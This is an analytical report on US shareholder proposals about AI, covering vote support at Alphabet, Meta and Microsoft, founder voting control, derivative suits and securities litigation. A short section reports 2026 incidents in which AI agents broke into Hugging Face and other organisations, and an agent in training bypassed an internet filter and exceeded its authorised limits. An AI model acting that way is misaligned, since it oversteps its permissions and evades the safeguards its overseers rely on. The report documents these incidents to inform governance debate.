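Glass Lewis' averages combine votes on different requests at different companies. Ten published results have the same average as its 2026 figure, 7.6%, so they are probably the ten proposals that Glass Lewis counted. They are the five at Alphabet, the three at Meta in the table, and two at Amazon, where a request about data centres and climate targets won 18.4% and the workers' council proposal won almost no support. Eight of the ten were at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders hold most of the votes. The average also gives the workers'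 council proposal the same weight as the proposal on training data.

Four requests in that group had also gone to a vote in 2025: those on AI data at Alphabet and Meta, and those on climate goals at Alphabet and Amazon. Their average support fell 0.6 points, from 12.7% to 12.1%, while the overall average fell 2.2 points, so the changed mix of proposals explains most of the decline in 2026.

The larger fall, from 2024 to 2025, is harder to explain that way. Only one of Alphabet's AI requests, the assessment of targeted advertising, came up in both years, and its support dropped by nearly a quarter, from 18.6% to 14.3%. If the 2024 average of 21.4% had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 16.5% in 2025 instead of 9.8%. The other seven points or so may again be due to the mix of proposals, which in 2025 included, for example, the report on discrimination in generative AI that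 won 0.5%. But one repeated request is weak evidence, and the split between falling support and the changed mix could easily be different.

Other shareholder proposals also lost support in 2025, so the decline in support for AI proposals was not mainly about AI. The law firm Fenwick, in *Shareholder Proposal Support Fell in 2025 And Activism Concentrated* (2025), found that average support fell from 17.1% to 12.5% at the S&P 100, a list of large American companies, and from 20.4% to 18.0% at the 150 largest public companies in Silicon Valley. At Alphabet, support for a report on children's safety online fell from 14.2% to 9.3%, a steeper drop than for the advertising request.

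The most obvious possible explanation for the fall in support is that large fund managers changed their votes. Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026) reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have pulled back from supporting climate proposals, amid disappointing results and a political backlash in the United States against environmental and social investing. They hold enough stock to produce a fall of this size. The advertising proposal at Alphabet lost about 559 million votes between 2024 and 2025, and BlackRock's present holding alone could account for some 350 million of them. These holdings show only that the explanation is possible, but American funds have to publish how they voted, and those records would show whether the big managers backed the proposal in 2024 and then turned against it.

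If the managers did retreat, they did so only on some issues. Support for equal voting rights at Alphabet stayed at about 31% from 2023 to 2026, so its outside shareholders were still willing to oppose the founders over voting power. Alphabet may be unusual, since Fenwick found that support across Silicon Valley fell most sharply for governance proposals, from 44.2% to 29.8%.

Conservative filers do not explain the fall in support. Of the ten results behind the 2026 average, the three from identified conservative filers averaged 8.0% and the other seven 7.5%. Shareholders seem to have judged the request rather than the politics of the group behind it. Most reject proposals that openly take a conservative side. At Alphabet in 2026, one on viewpoint diversity and one on politicised content moderation won about 0.2% of the vote each. But the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group,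 filed the most popular AI proposal at both Alphabet and Meta.

Proxy advisers could also have caused a fall in support by turning against AI proposals, because many institutions follow their advice. The available evidence suggests they did not, but it concerns other subjects and so does not rule out a change in their advice on AI. According to Alliance Advisors' *2025 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2025), Glass Lewis supported 75% of governance proposals in 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025, while ISS, the other large adviser, went from 64% to 63%. Glass Lewis (2025) also recommended voting for a social proposal at Meta's 2025 meeting, a request for a report on hate speech that the board opposed.

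Companies have published more about AI, which gives investors less reason to demand a report. *AI in Focus in 2025* (Mishra, 2025) reports ISS-Corporate's finding that the share of companies disclosing some board oversight of AI rose by more than 84% in a year and more than 150% since 2022. Two of Alphabet's results fit this explanation well. Support for the misinformation report fell from 17.6% in 2024 to 9.3% in 2026, and support for board oversight of AI fell from 7.4% to 3.7%. The new risk committee was set up between those votes. Both requests lost about half their support, more than the general decline of 2025 would suggest.

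The proposal on AI data is an exception. Alphabet's board said existing frameworks already provided comprehensive oversight of data, but support for the proposal did not change. Misinformation may also have seemed more urgent in 2024 because of the US presidential election.

The general turn against shareholder proposals and the changing mix probably explain most of the fall, with better disclosure adding to it on particular subjects. Of these causes, only the general turn and better disclosure would mean that investors had become less willing to press companies on AI.

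### How many proposals there have been

The broadest survey of these proposals is ISS's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra, 2025), which runs to the middle of 2025. It counts proposals that are explicitly about AI and also proposals at companies for which AI is a substantial part of the business. A request for emissions targets can therefore count as an AI proposal if the company receiving it has large data centres. Most of the proposals concern social matters such as child safety, workers' rights, privacy and misinformation. Each year, some have also concerned board oversight and others the environment.

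The survey found that the number of AI-related proposals on ballots did not drop in 2025, although environmental and social proposals overall became much rarer after the SEC made it easier for companies to exclude them. Support for AI-related proposals did decline, but by less than support for environmental and social proposals as a whole. The exception was the small group of AI-related proposals about the environment.

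That is less severe than the drop in Glass Lewis' averages, which more than halved in a single year. The two don't necessarily conflict, because Mishra covers the whole market and uses a wide definition, while Glass Lewis' figures come from three companies, where a few unpopular proposals can pull the average down.

Counts of AI proposals also vary considerably with the definition. The consultancy FTI found four in 2022, seven in 2023 and 16 in the first half of 2024, according to The Consulting Report's *FTI Consulting Report Shows Surge in AI-Related Shareholder Proposals in 2024*. ISS-Corporate, in a separate memorandum on the same period, found that the number more than quadrupled in 2024. Both counts rose, but some of the growth may come from filers recasting old concerns as AI concerns, as they did with Alphabet's advertising.

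FTI's count also includes proposals at companies outside technology. The AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, filed proposals at six companies asking for transparency about how they use AI. In 2024 filers also approached Netflix, Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. Glass Lewis links this to the 2023 actors' and writers' strikes. By 2025 the votes were concentrated in technology and related businesses.

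### Do shareholders want safer technology than managers do?

The academic study *Technology governance shareholder activism* argues that shareholders should prefer technologies that do less harm to society than the ones executives would choose. To look for signs of this conflict, the researchers searched the annual meeting documents of the 50 largest technology firms for proposals meant to steer technology towards less risk for society.

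Such proposals grew rapidly from 2015 and made up a fifth of all shareholder proposals at these firms by 2024. Shareholders at Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft raised concerns about AI and cloud computing, and in some cases influenced what the company did. The researchers see this as part of a wider social movement that turned to companies because legislation was blocked. They conclude that a technology firm is better understood as a place where groups with different interests compete for influence than as a single actor. They think this also explains why executives work so hard to keep control of the votes.

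The growth in proposals is good evidence that some shareholders disagree with company managers about technology. It is weaker evidence about shareholders as a class, because a filer needs only a small stake and few other shareholders vote in favor. None of Alphabet's AI proposals in 2026 won a majority even among outside shareholders. A defender of the theory could reply that index-fund managers cast many of those votes on behalf of savers who might want something different. Fund managers may also vote no for reasons largely unrelated to the technology, such as avoiding a political fight. Vote totals cannot settle that dispute, because they don't show why fund managers voted as they did or what the savers wanted.

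### No recorded vote on loss of control or the pace of development

No proposal in Alphabet's results from 2023 to 2026, or on Meta's ballots of 2023, 2025 and 2026, specifically addressed humans losing control of an AI system, the use of AI to kill on a large scale, or slowing AI development. Mishra's list of topics for the American market as a whole, which is not meant to be complete, does not include those subjects either. Its closest entries are "weapons development" and checks on how customers use a product in surveillance, censorship and conflict.

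Besides the request about Alphabet's audit committee, two others are related to the subject but don't address it directly. Microsoft's filers are worried about armies and police forces misusing AI against civilians, but these are identifiable customers whom the company could refuse to serve. The National Legal and Policy Center's request covers risks to public welfare, but only risks from the data.

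The votes therefore don't directly show how investors would treat a request about catastrophic risk. Glass Lewis' reading of the 2026 results suggests that such a request would do better if the filer could point to a specific failure and propose a modest remedy. Filers had few such failures to cite in the early votes, but they have more now, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The law was probably not the main obstacle, since Rule 14a-8 left room for a request about catastrophic risk.

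## What companies changed after investors pressed them

Investors may have influenced a company even when few shareholders voted for their proposal, because a board can give filers what they asked for after they lose the vote. But companies also change course for other reasons, and campaigners tend to claim credit. A change is good evidence of investor influence if it came after investors began pressing, matches what they requested, and isn't better explained by something else, such as a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation. The pressure should be dated from the investors' first letter or filing, since a board may act early to avoid a vote.

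This test will miss cases where investors had a small influence on a decision that others were already pushing for. A looser test would be worse, because almost anything a big technology company now does about AI comes after a complaint from some shareholder.

### Promises to publish

In 2021 Arjuna Capital, a wealth management firm, asked Microsoft to be more open about sexual harassment claims, and 78% of shareholders supported the proposal. According to shado's *Won’t somebody please think of the (AI) shareholders?* (2025), Microsoft then committed to public assessments of its processes and to publishing median pay gaps by race and gender. The commitment closely matched the request. Microsoft also faced pressure from news coverage of harassment at the company that year, but the vote best explains why it chose this remedy.

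It is the clearest success in the record, but it had nothing to do with AI. Microsoft also has no controlling founder, and it could publish the assessments without changing a product.

Arjuna later asked Microsoft to account for the risks of its AI, and shado credits that request with producing a "long, and slightly underwhelming report", presumably Microsoft's first Responsible AI Transparency Report, from May 2024. The claim is weak because Microsoft had already promised an annual report of this kind in July 2023, as one of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House, and shareholders did not vote on Arjuna's request until that December. The filers do not seem to have got what they wanted. Open MIC, a group that runs shareholder campaigns at technology companies, refiled the proposal with Arjuna and the campaign group Ekō in July 2024, according to its *Generative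 artificial intelligence misinformation and disinformation*. They again urged Microsoft to measure and report the risks of misinformation from its AI products.

Withdrawn proposals can be better evidence than lost votes, because the filer and the company have usually agreed on terms that are known. Filers have reached several such agreements over AI at other companies. SHARE, the Canadian investor group that filed the AI oversight proposal at Alphabet for the United Church's pension plan, withdrew a proposal at the health insurer UnitedHealth in return for a promised report on the ethical guidelines, limits and complaints procedures that apply to the insurer's use of AI. The AFL-CIO withdrew proposals at Disney and Comcast in 2024 after both agreed to disclose more about their use of AI, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Shareholders push for big tech to report on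 human rights risks* (2024).

No comparable agreement about AI is publicly known at Microsoft, Alphabet or Meta. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility's database (ICCR, 2026) lists the 2026 Alphabet proposals on misinformation and AI oversight as "Filed", and both went to a vote.

In the nearest case, an older one about advertising, filers withdrew a proposal at Alphabet after Google dropped FLoC, a system that would have grouped people by their browsing habits so that advertisers could target them. Google replaced it with Topics, another targeting technology. This is one of the few product changes in this record, but privacy groups and rival browser makers had publicly attacked FLoC for months, and their criticism explains the decision at least as well as the shareholder proposal does.

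UnitedHealth, Disney and Comcast all made agreements about disclosure, but none of them promised to build or use AI differently. Writing a report may still lead managers to discover and fix a problem, and outsiders who read it may spot one that the managers missed.

### Alphabet's new risk committee

Alphabet's board created its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited it the following spring as a reason to vote against the proposal on AI oversight. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that this was the only proposal on the ballot that could be said to have influenced the company, and that any influence came before the vote. A lawsuit is a much better explanation for the committee than investor pressure, although the timing fits pressure from Trillium, which had asked for something similar in 2024.

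In December 2021 two public pension funds, one for Detroit's police and firefighters and one for employees of Bucks County, brought a derivative suit against Alphabet's leaders over Google's allegedly monopolistic practices. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue on the company's behalf and the company receives any benefit. The directors denied wrongdoing, and the two sides settled in spring 2025. Scott+Scott's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025) required the board to move certain regulatory and compliance matters from its audit committee to a new "Risk and Compliance Committee". Judge Rita Lin entered final judgment on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025), and Alphabet set up the committee that month.

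Shareholders forced the change through a lawsuit over monopoly. Page and Brin could not use their majority of the votes to defeat it. Lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg Tax for *Alphabet's $500 Million Settlement Shows Need for Risk Oversight* (2025) called the case a reminder that derivative suits can compel internal reform. The settlement also requires Alphabet to preserve the chat messages of employees whose records it must keep for litigation. The court can enforce these terms, most of which last at least four years, whereas a board may ignore an advisory proposal even if it passes.

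The settlement's effect is harder to measure. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* lists the same three members and the same chair for the new committee and the audit committee. The new committee met once in 2025. Alphabet also agreed to spend at least $500 million on compliance over up to ten years, which is about 0.04% of its 2025 profit each year if spread evenly over ten years. In its *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), Alphabet told the court that the sum was a guaranteed minimum and that it did not track all its compliance spending centrally. It may therefore have spent much of this money even without the settlement.

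Judge Lin also had doubts. According to a hearing transcript published by Alphabet (2025), she saw "real value" in the committee but noted that the core allegation was that insiders had captured the board.

The committee also differs from the charter change that the AI filers requested. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board replied that the new committee helps oversee AI risks "as needed" and that broad charters let committees respond flexibly. Investors worried about dangerous models therefore have a committee that may examine them but has no stated duty to do so. The filers also complained that when Alphabet rewrote the charters in October 2025, it removed oversight of civil and human rights, which it had added in 2020. The board answered that all the directors together oversee AI's human rights risks. If the filers are right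 about the charters, the reorganisation that the pension funds had won also removed the civil and human rights oversight that the filers wanted.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft cut off a customer, which went further than publishing a report or setting up a committee. Its employees had been raising concerns about its work for the Israeli military since 2024, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, but the company's first review failed to identify the misuse. *Gaza accusations at centre of Microsoft shareholder resolution* (Combs, 2025) reported on 14 July 2025 that shareholders had filed a proposal on human rights checks. The filers cited reports that Israel had used Microsoft's AI and cloud services in attacks on Palestinian civilians, according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025).

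In August the Guardian reported on the Israeli surveillance data held in Azure, drawing partly on leaked Microsoft documents. Microsoft opened a second review. In September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after finding evidence that supported parts of the report. Shareholders rejected the proposal in December.

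The filing came before the cut-off, but the filers had asked only for a report, and press coverage better explains what Microsoft did. The filers say that the company carried out the second review only after media reports had identified the misuse. The leaks suggest that insiders contributed more than shareholders did. Employees who protested openly risked their jobs, and Microsoft fired four of them in 2025. Investor Advocates for Social Justice fears that the firings will discourage others from reporting harm, which would weaken the checks that the filers want the company to assess.

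Shareholders can claim somewhat more credit for what followed. In June 2026, six months after more than a quarter of the votes went against the board, Microsoft published a summary of the second review, though it had promised to share the findings anyway. The summary falls well short of the assessment the filers requested. They say it leaves out the method and does not address whether the military used the surveillance data to choose targets in Gaza.

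### Meta and child safety

Meta's board resisted shareholder proposals on child safety for years. In August 2026 the company agreed to change its products in a settlement with US states (NPR, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta will hide like counts on minors' posts, ban cosmetic surgery filters for minors, and offer young users a feed without algorithmic personalisation. An independent auditor will have wide access to information and may talk to the states' attorneys general.

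NPR puts Meta's settlement payment at up to $17 billion over ten years. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B to settle social media addiction* (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) gives the company's figure of about $18 billion, of which $5.3 billion depends on similar measures and payments by TikTok and YouTube. The settlement still needed a judge's approval when Meta announced it.

The states were clearly the main cause of Meta's changes. A coalition of 29 attorneys general sued in 2023, others joined, and Meta settled in the second week of the trial. The changes also go far beyond the report on deepfakes that shareholders requested in 2025. Shareholders may have helped keep attention on the subject, but the prospect of a verdict gave Meta enough reason to act without them.

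The states, unlike Meta's shareholders, could also address competition. Teenagers limited to two hours on Instagram may spend a third hour on TikTok, so the settlement tightens Meta's limit to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms. A shareholder proposal applies to only one company, so its board can always answer that rivals will carry on. An AI developer would probably say the same if its shareholders asked it to delay a model.

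Meta moved away from its outside shareholders' position on misinformation. Open MIC calculated that 53.6% of the independent vote in 2024 supported a proposal on misinformation from generative AI. In early 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would cut back its content moderation, citing free speech. He did not directly refuse the shareholders' request, since moderation covers much more than AI, but the vote does not seem to have made Meta more cautious about misinformation.

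### Safety policies, training runs and releases

No public evidence appears to connect a shareholder's request to any of the six developers' decisions about how to train or test a frontier model or when to release it. The same is true of their frontier safety policies, which set out what dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic made one of the largest changes to such a policy in 2026 when it loosened its own in February, dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

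After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of this training until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

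OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic's pause followed incidents too. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

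These pauses changed what the companies trained and released, which no shareholder proposal in the voting record has done. They came soon after specific failures, and the companies cited safety and security as the reasons. Both companies were private at the time, so shareholders could not have used Rule 14a-8 to submit proposals to them. Meta, a listed company, delayed its Muse model, and Zuckerberg attributed the delay to safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

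Anthropic's managers may still have been thinking about investors. The company was less than three months from selling shares to the public, and another break-in by its models could have spoiled the sale. A long pause could also have spoiled it by slowing the growth that buyers were paying for. Without internal records, nobody outside the company can tell which risk mattered more to the managers, or whether either did.

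### The case for private engagement

Defenders of engagement would say that this evidence misses most of their work, which happens in private and can take years. Kevin Reilly of ShareAction, a British charity that organises investor campaigns, told shado that a company may ignore campaigners for six months until a conversation with the board or chief executive gets a stalled internal issue moving. He also expects that if one company acts in an industry with ten or fewer major companies, many others will follow. In a successful campaign outside technology, ShareAction worked with unions in 2022 to influence shareholders of the supermarket chain Sainsbury's, and more than 19,000 London employees gained a living wage.

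It is plausible that some changes made under investor pressure never become public. A manager who adds a month of testing after a call from a large fund has little reason to announce it, and the fund may keep quiet to preserve its access to the manager. Lara Groves of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told shado that anyone who wants to influence executives at big technology companies has to work through shareholders or venture capitalists. She also warned that the resulting change is "extremely incremental", and joked about campaigners who celebrate an impact assessment while the business model stays the same.

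The available accounts of private talks with Alphabet are not encouraging. Open MIC complains in *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023) that neither Alphabet nor Amazon got in touch about any of the proposals it supported that year. The shareholders behind the proposal on targeted advertising did meet with Alphabet three times, but as far as they knew, the company still had not carried out the human rights assessment they wanted.

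Investors could make a stronger case that their pressure changed a company by keeping better records. A fund could write down each request it makes, with the date and the company's plans at the time, and deposit the list with a third party. After perhaps two years, it would publish all the requests and their outcomes, including the refusals, because a fund that asks for fifty things will get a few of them by luck. A convincing entry might show that the fund asked for outside testing in March, when the developer had none planned, and that the developer added it in May with no accident or new law in between. Comparing that developer with others that no investor had approached would help to show whether the change would have happened anyway. Statistical studies of engagement in other industries use similar comparisons.

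The best evidence would be board minutes or emails in which managers gave an investor's request as their reason for a change. Outsiders rarely see such documents, but shareholders have some legal right to inspect a company's records. The Detroit and Bucks County funds used that right to obtain board materials from Alphabet before they sued, and the company later gave them about 133,000 more documents in confidence for the settlement talks. All of these documents were about antitrust. A pension fund with good grounds to suspect that directors had ignored warnings about a model could also ask to inspect the company's records.

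## What founder-controlled shares block, and what they do not

An antitrust lawsuit changed how Alphabet's board works, while years of shareholder proposals on AI did not. Founder control explains only part of this difference. The founders can outvote all other shareholders but cannot vote down a lawsuit. Without the founders' votes, however, shareholders would have backed equal voting rights in 2026 by a large margin but still rejected every AI proposal on the ballot.

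### The arithmetic at Alphabet

Alphabet (2026) counted 5,823,665,113 Class A shares in April 2026, with one vote each, and 835,779,041 Class B shares, with ten votes each. Class B therefore had about 8.36 billion votes to Class A's 5.82 billion. If every Class A holder had voted for a proposal and every Class B holder against it, the proposal would have lost by about 2.5 billion votes, with 41% support. Larry Page and Sergey Brin could defeat a proposal without the other Class B holders, because together they have 52.7% of the votes.

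In practice the ceiling is lower than 41%, because many Class A holders don't vote. In June 2026, shareholders cast about 12.35 billion votes for or against equal voting. If that total included all the Class B votes, outside shareholders cast only about 32% of it. The proposal won 31%, close to the most it could have won without Class B support.

The founders can keep this control without buying any stock. Page held 389,051,160 Class B shares in both 2024 and 2026, yet his share of the votes rose from 26.7% (Alphabet, 2024) to 27.4%. When an owner sells a Class B share, it becomes a Class A share and loses nine of its ten votes. Alphabet has also bought back Class A shares. Both changes reduce the total number of votes, so anyone who keeps their Class B shares holds a larger percentage. Issuing new stock need not weaken the founders much either. After the company's 2026 share offering, Class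 B still carried 58.8% of the votes.

### Estimating what outside shareholders wanted

Alphabet does not publish its results by share class, so the outside shareholders' vote has to be estimated. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* does this by assuming that every Class B holder voted as the board recommended.

The proposal on AI data received 1,511 million votes in favor and 10,807 million against. If all 8,358 million Class B votes were cast against it, outside shareholders cast the other 2,449 million votes against, and 38% of their 3,960 million votes were in favor. On the same assumption, outside shareholders cast 3,847 million votes for equal voting and 145 million against, or 96% support.

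The method's weak point is its assumption that all Class B holders voted with the board. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was no longer a director in 2024 but held 54.1 million Class B shares, worth 541 million votes. If he did not vote or voted against the board, the method subtracts votes the board never received and overstates outside support.

The 2024 vote on equal voting suggests that this happened. By Alphabet's count, the votes against exceeded the total Class B vote by only about 6 million. If all Class B votes had been cast against the proposal, 99.8% of outside votes would have been in favor, which is hard to believe because some small shareholders usually side with the board. A more cautious estimate subtracts only the votes of directors and top executives, and counts everyone else, including Schmidt, as outsiders. The table gives both estimates, excluding abstentions.

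| Year | Proposal at Alphabet | Reported support | Outside support, all Class B votes removed | Outside support, only directors' and executives' votes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Equal voting | 31.3% | 99.8% | 81% |
| 2024 | Human rights assessment of AI-driven targeted advertising | 18.6% | 59% | 48% |
| 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 17.6% | 56% | 46% |
| 2024 | Board oversight of AI | 7.4% | 24% | 19% |
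| 2026 | Equal voting | 31.2% | 96% | 83% |
| 2026 | Report on oversight of the data used for AI | 12.3% | 38% | 33% |
| 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 29% | 25% |
| 2026 | Disclosure on climate goals and data centres | 7.4% | 23% | 20% |
| 2026 | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 12% | 10% |
| 2026 | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 5% | 4% |

### Why AI proposals lose

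In 2026, equal voting would have passed easily on either estimate, and no AI proposal would have come close to passing.

The 2024 results are less clear. The proposals on advertising and misinformation won a majority of outside votes by one estimate and fell just short by the other. At Meta that year, a misinformation proposal won 53.6% of the independent vote by Open MIC's calculation. The founders' votes may therefore have decided the outcome of two or three AI proposals. The proposals were advisory, so the boards could still have ignored a majority, but they would have had to do so openly.

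The founders' voting power does not explain why support then fell. Class B shares' portion of Alphabet's votes barely changed, from 59.6% in 2024 to 58.9% in 2026, while reported support for a report on AI misinformation dropped by almost half. The drop must have come from outside shareholders or from the way filers wrote their requests.

Microsoft is a useful comparison because it has no founder share class, so its reported results need no adjustment. Its two proposals on human rights and AI received 26% to 27% of the vote in 2025, slightly less than the AI data proposal received from Alphabet's outside shareholders. Apple, which also gives every share one vote, recorded just over 36% for its AI proposal in 2024. The comparison is rough because the requests differ, but it shows that AI proposals also lose at companies where no founder can block them. Popular proposals can pass at such companies,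 as one on sexual harassment did at Microsoft in 2021.

Founder control might also lower support indirectly. A fund manager who knows that a proposal will fail has little reason to study it and can easily vote with the board instead. But proposals for equal voting rights have no more chance of passing at Alphabet than AI proposals do, and outside shareholders still vote for them almost unanimously. They seem willing to support a proposal that will fail when they agree with it. However, many large investors have a standing policy in favor of one vote per share, while they may have no settled view on training data.

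Founder control therefore explains why outside shareholders cannot get their way even when they agree with each other, but not why most of them voted against AI proposals in 2025 and 2026.

### Meta and SpaceX

At Meta's meeting in May 2026, holders of 1,758,006,749 Class A shares and 342,307,492 Class B shares attended or voted by proxy, according to Meta (2026). At ten votes each, the Class B shares had 3.42 billion votes, or 66% of the votes represented there. Zuckerberg has 60.8% of all Meta's votes, but his share at the meeting is larger because he votes all his stock and many other holders do not vote.

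At Meta, the proposal for equal voting won 26.5% of the vote. If all the Class B votes went against it, at least 78% of the outside votes were in favor. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the Class A count includes shares whose brokers had no instructions and so could not vote on shareholder proposals. The proposal for a report on AI data won 10.2%, or by the same calculation 30% of outside votes or slightly more. As at Alphabet, most outside votes supported equal voting but not the AI report.

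Another proposal on Meta's ballot asked the company to publish separate results for each class of shares from 2027, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Those results would have made estimates like the ones above unnecessary. The same method estimates that this proposal won about 59% of outside votes, whereas Glass Lewis describes its support as just short of a majority. Estimates this rough can distinguish 78% support from 30%, but they cannot show whether a close vote reached a majority.

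Elon Musk controls SpaceX, and so xAI, more tightly than Zuckerberg controls Meta. He held 85.1% of the votes before the listing, so a proposal he opposed could have won at most 14.9%. A proposal that has been voted on twice in five years needs 15% to return to the ballot. The new shares will have diluted Musk's stake a little, so the other shareholders might now reach that threshold, but only if almost all of them voted and all who did supported the proposal.

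### The case for founder control

Alphabet's board argues that its share structure "insulates us from short-term pressures" and lets the company make large investments, such as those in AI, that take years to pay off. The founders made the same case to investors when Google listed in 2004, so people who bought the stock later could have known what to expect.

Founder control could also make it easier to delay a model for safety reasons. Suppose a company's tests show that its next model sometimes breaks out of the systems meant to contain it, and that fixing this would take six months. Rivals would release models in the meantime, and the share price would probably fall. A chief executive without a controlling stake might worry about losing the job, particularly if an activist fund had started buying shares. Zuckerberg or Musk could accept the delay without asking anyone. When Alphabet lost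 $100 billion of market value over Bard, its founders were in no danger of losing control of the company.

Founders who control the votes can speed up AI development as well as slow it down, and Alphabet has sped up considerably under its founders' control. Its capital spending rose 74% in 2025, to $91.4 billion. In defending the share structure, the board praises "calculated risks" and does not mention restraint. Meta's delay of its Muse model better supports the case for founder control. But Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed or limited AI work for safety reasons without a founder who held most of the votes, so such restraint does not require a controlling founder.

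### The case against it

The filers of the equal-voting proposal at Alphabet say it would improve accountability and protect long-term value. They cite the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other asset owners, which recommends that companies phase out unequal voting rights within seven years of listing. Alphabet, which listed as Google in 2004, would have done so by 2011 under this recommendation.

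Critics also object to the gap between the founders' power and their stake. Page and Brin's Class B stock amounts to about 6% of Alphabet's shares, so other shareholders bear most of the loss if they make a bad decision. The problem is larger for AI, because a serious accident would also harm people who own no shares. If a founder with a majority of the votes misjudges a danger, nobody inside the company can overrule him.

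Alphabet's board replies that most directors are independent of management, that an independent chair leads them, and that shareholders elect all of them every year. But the founders' votes count in those elections too. The chair, John Hennessy, won 85% of all votes in 2026, or about 54% of outside votes with Class B removed. In 2024 he won about 46% of outside votes by that method and 56% by the more cautious one. Most outside votes may therefore have gone against him that year, but he kept his seat comfortably.

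The founders' votes also gave Alphabet's executive pay programme a majority it would otherwise have lacked. Alphabet reported about 81% support in 2026, but excluding Class B votes, support was only about 41%. Shareholders will not vote on pay again until 2029.

Equal voting would not necessarily make Alphabet's AI safer. Perhaps 10% to 12% of outside votes supported a modest request to put AI oversight into the audit committee's charter. If outside shareholders took control, they might well care more about falling behind OpenAI than about safety. Equal voting would mainly let them replace the board if their views changed, for example after an accident. Today they would have to persuade Page and Brin first.

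### Suing directors for poor oversight

Shareholders with almost no votes can still bring a derivative suit like the one over Google's alleged monopoly. They must usually first persuade a judge that the board cannot fairly decide whether to bring the case. The judge may agree if the directors depend on the founder they would have to sue.

Proving the claim is much harder. Under the standard a Delaware court set out in *Caremark* (1996), plaintiffs have to show bad faith. They can do this by showing that directors made no real attempt to set up a system for learning about a central risk, or that they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. A board that received reports on a dangerous model, discussed them and made a terrible decision would probably win.

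Courts do sometimes let such cases proceed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety. For a frontier AI developer, a comparable failure might be a board that never asked whether the company's models could break into other companies' computers.

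The standard protects directors in court if they have a process, whatever its quality. This gives boards a reason to create committees and take minutes, and someone may act on information that reaches a committee. But directors are also protected by a committee that meets and approves everything.

Delaware judges are also much more willing to blame directors for ignoring illegal conduct than for accepting a business risk. Training a dangerous model may break no law, leaving shareholders little to sue over. If the law required safety tests, shareholders could more easily sue directors who ignored missing tests, so regulation would strengthen this kind of investor pressure.

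Since 2025, Texas law has let listed companies restrict derivative suits in advance by requiring plaintiffs to own a minimum stake, which a company can set as high as 3% of its shares. At a company as large as SpaceX, 3% is worth tens of billions of dollars, so a minimum that high would shut out nearly everyone but the biggest fund managers.

### Suing over misleading claims about AI

In an ordinary US securities fraud case, investors who lost money on a stock must prove that the company deliberately or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important. They must also show that they relied on the statement when they traded, which courts often presume for widely traded stocks, and that the deception caused their losses, rather than something else such as a general fall in technology shares. The law protects most forecasts that come with proper warnings, and judges tend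 to dismiss complaints about vaguely optimistic statements.

A developer runs little legal risk by telling investors that it "takes safety seriously". The risk is greater if it says outside experts tested every model before release when its managers know that two were not tested.

The rules are stricter for the documents a company issues when it sells new shares, because buyers who sue over a false statement in them do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. SpaceX and Anthropic both listed in 2026, so their descriptions of AI risk in those documents expose them to more legal risk than an executive's remark at a conference. This may give companies a reason to disclose dangers they would rather not discuss, but it may also encourage them to list every conceivable risk in language so general that readers learn little.

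In June 2026 shareholders sued Microsoft, claiming that it exaggerated the success of its Copilot assistant, described its partnership with OpenAI too favorably, and hid weakness in its cloud business while spending billions on AI infrastructure (Okemwa, 2026, *Shareholders say Microsoft’s AI story doesn’t match reality as Azure's growth plateaus*). To win, they will have to show that executives knew, or recklessly ignored, that the business was doing worse than they said.

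As Okemwa describes it, the complaint is financial and alleges that Microsoft's AI products sold less well than the company led investors to believe. A victory for the plaintiffs might make executives more careful about what they promise, and less hype could reduce some of the pressure to race to build larger models. But a victory would not require Microsoft to change how it tests models, and executives could also respond by trying harder to fulfill their optimistic claims.

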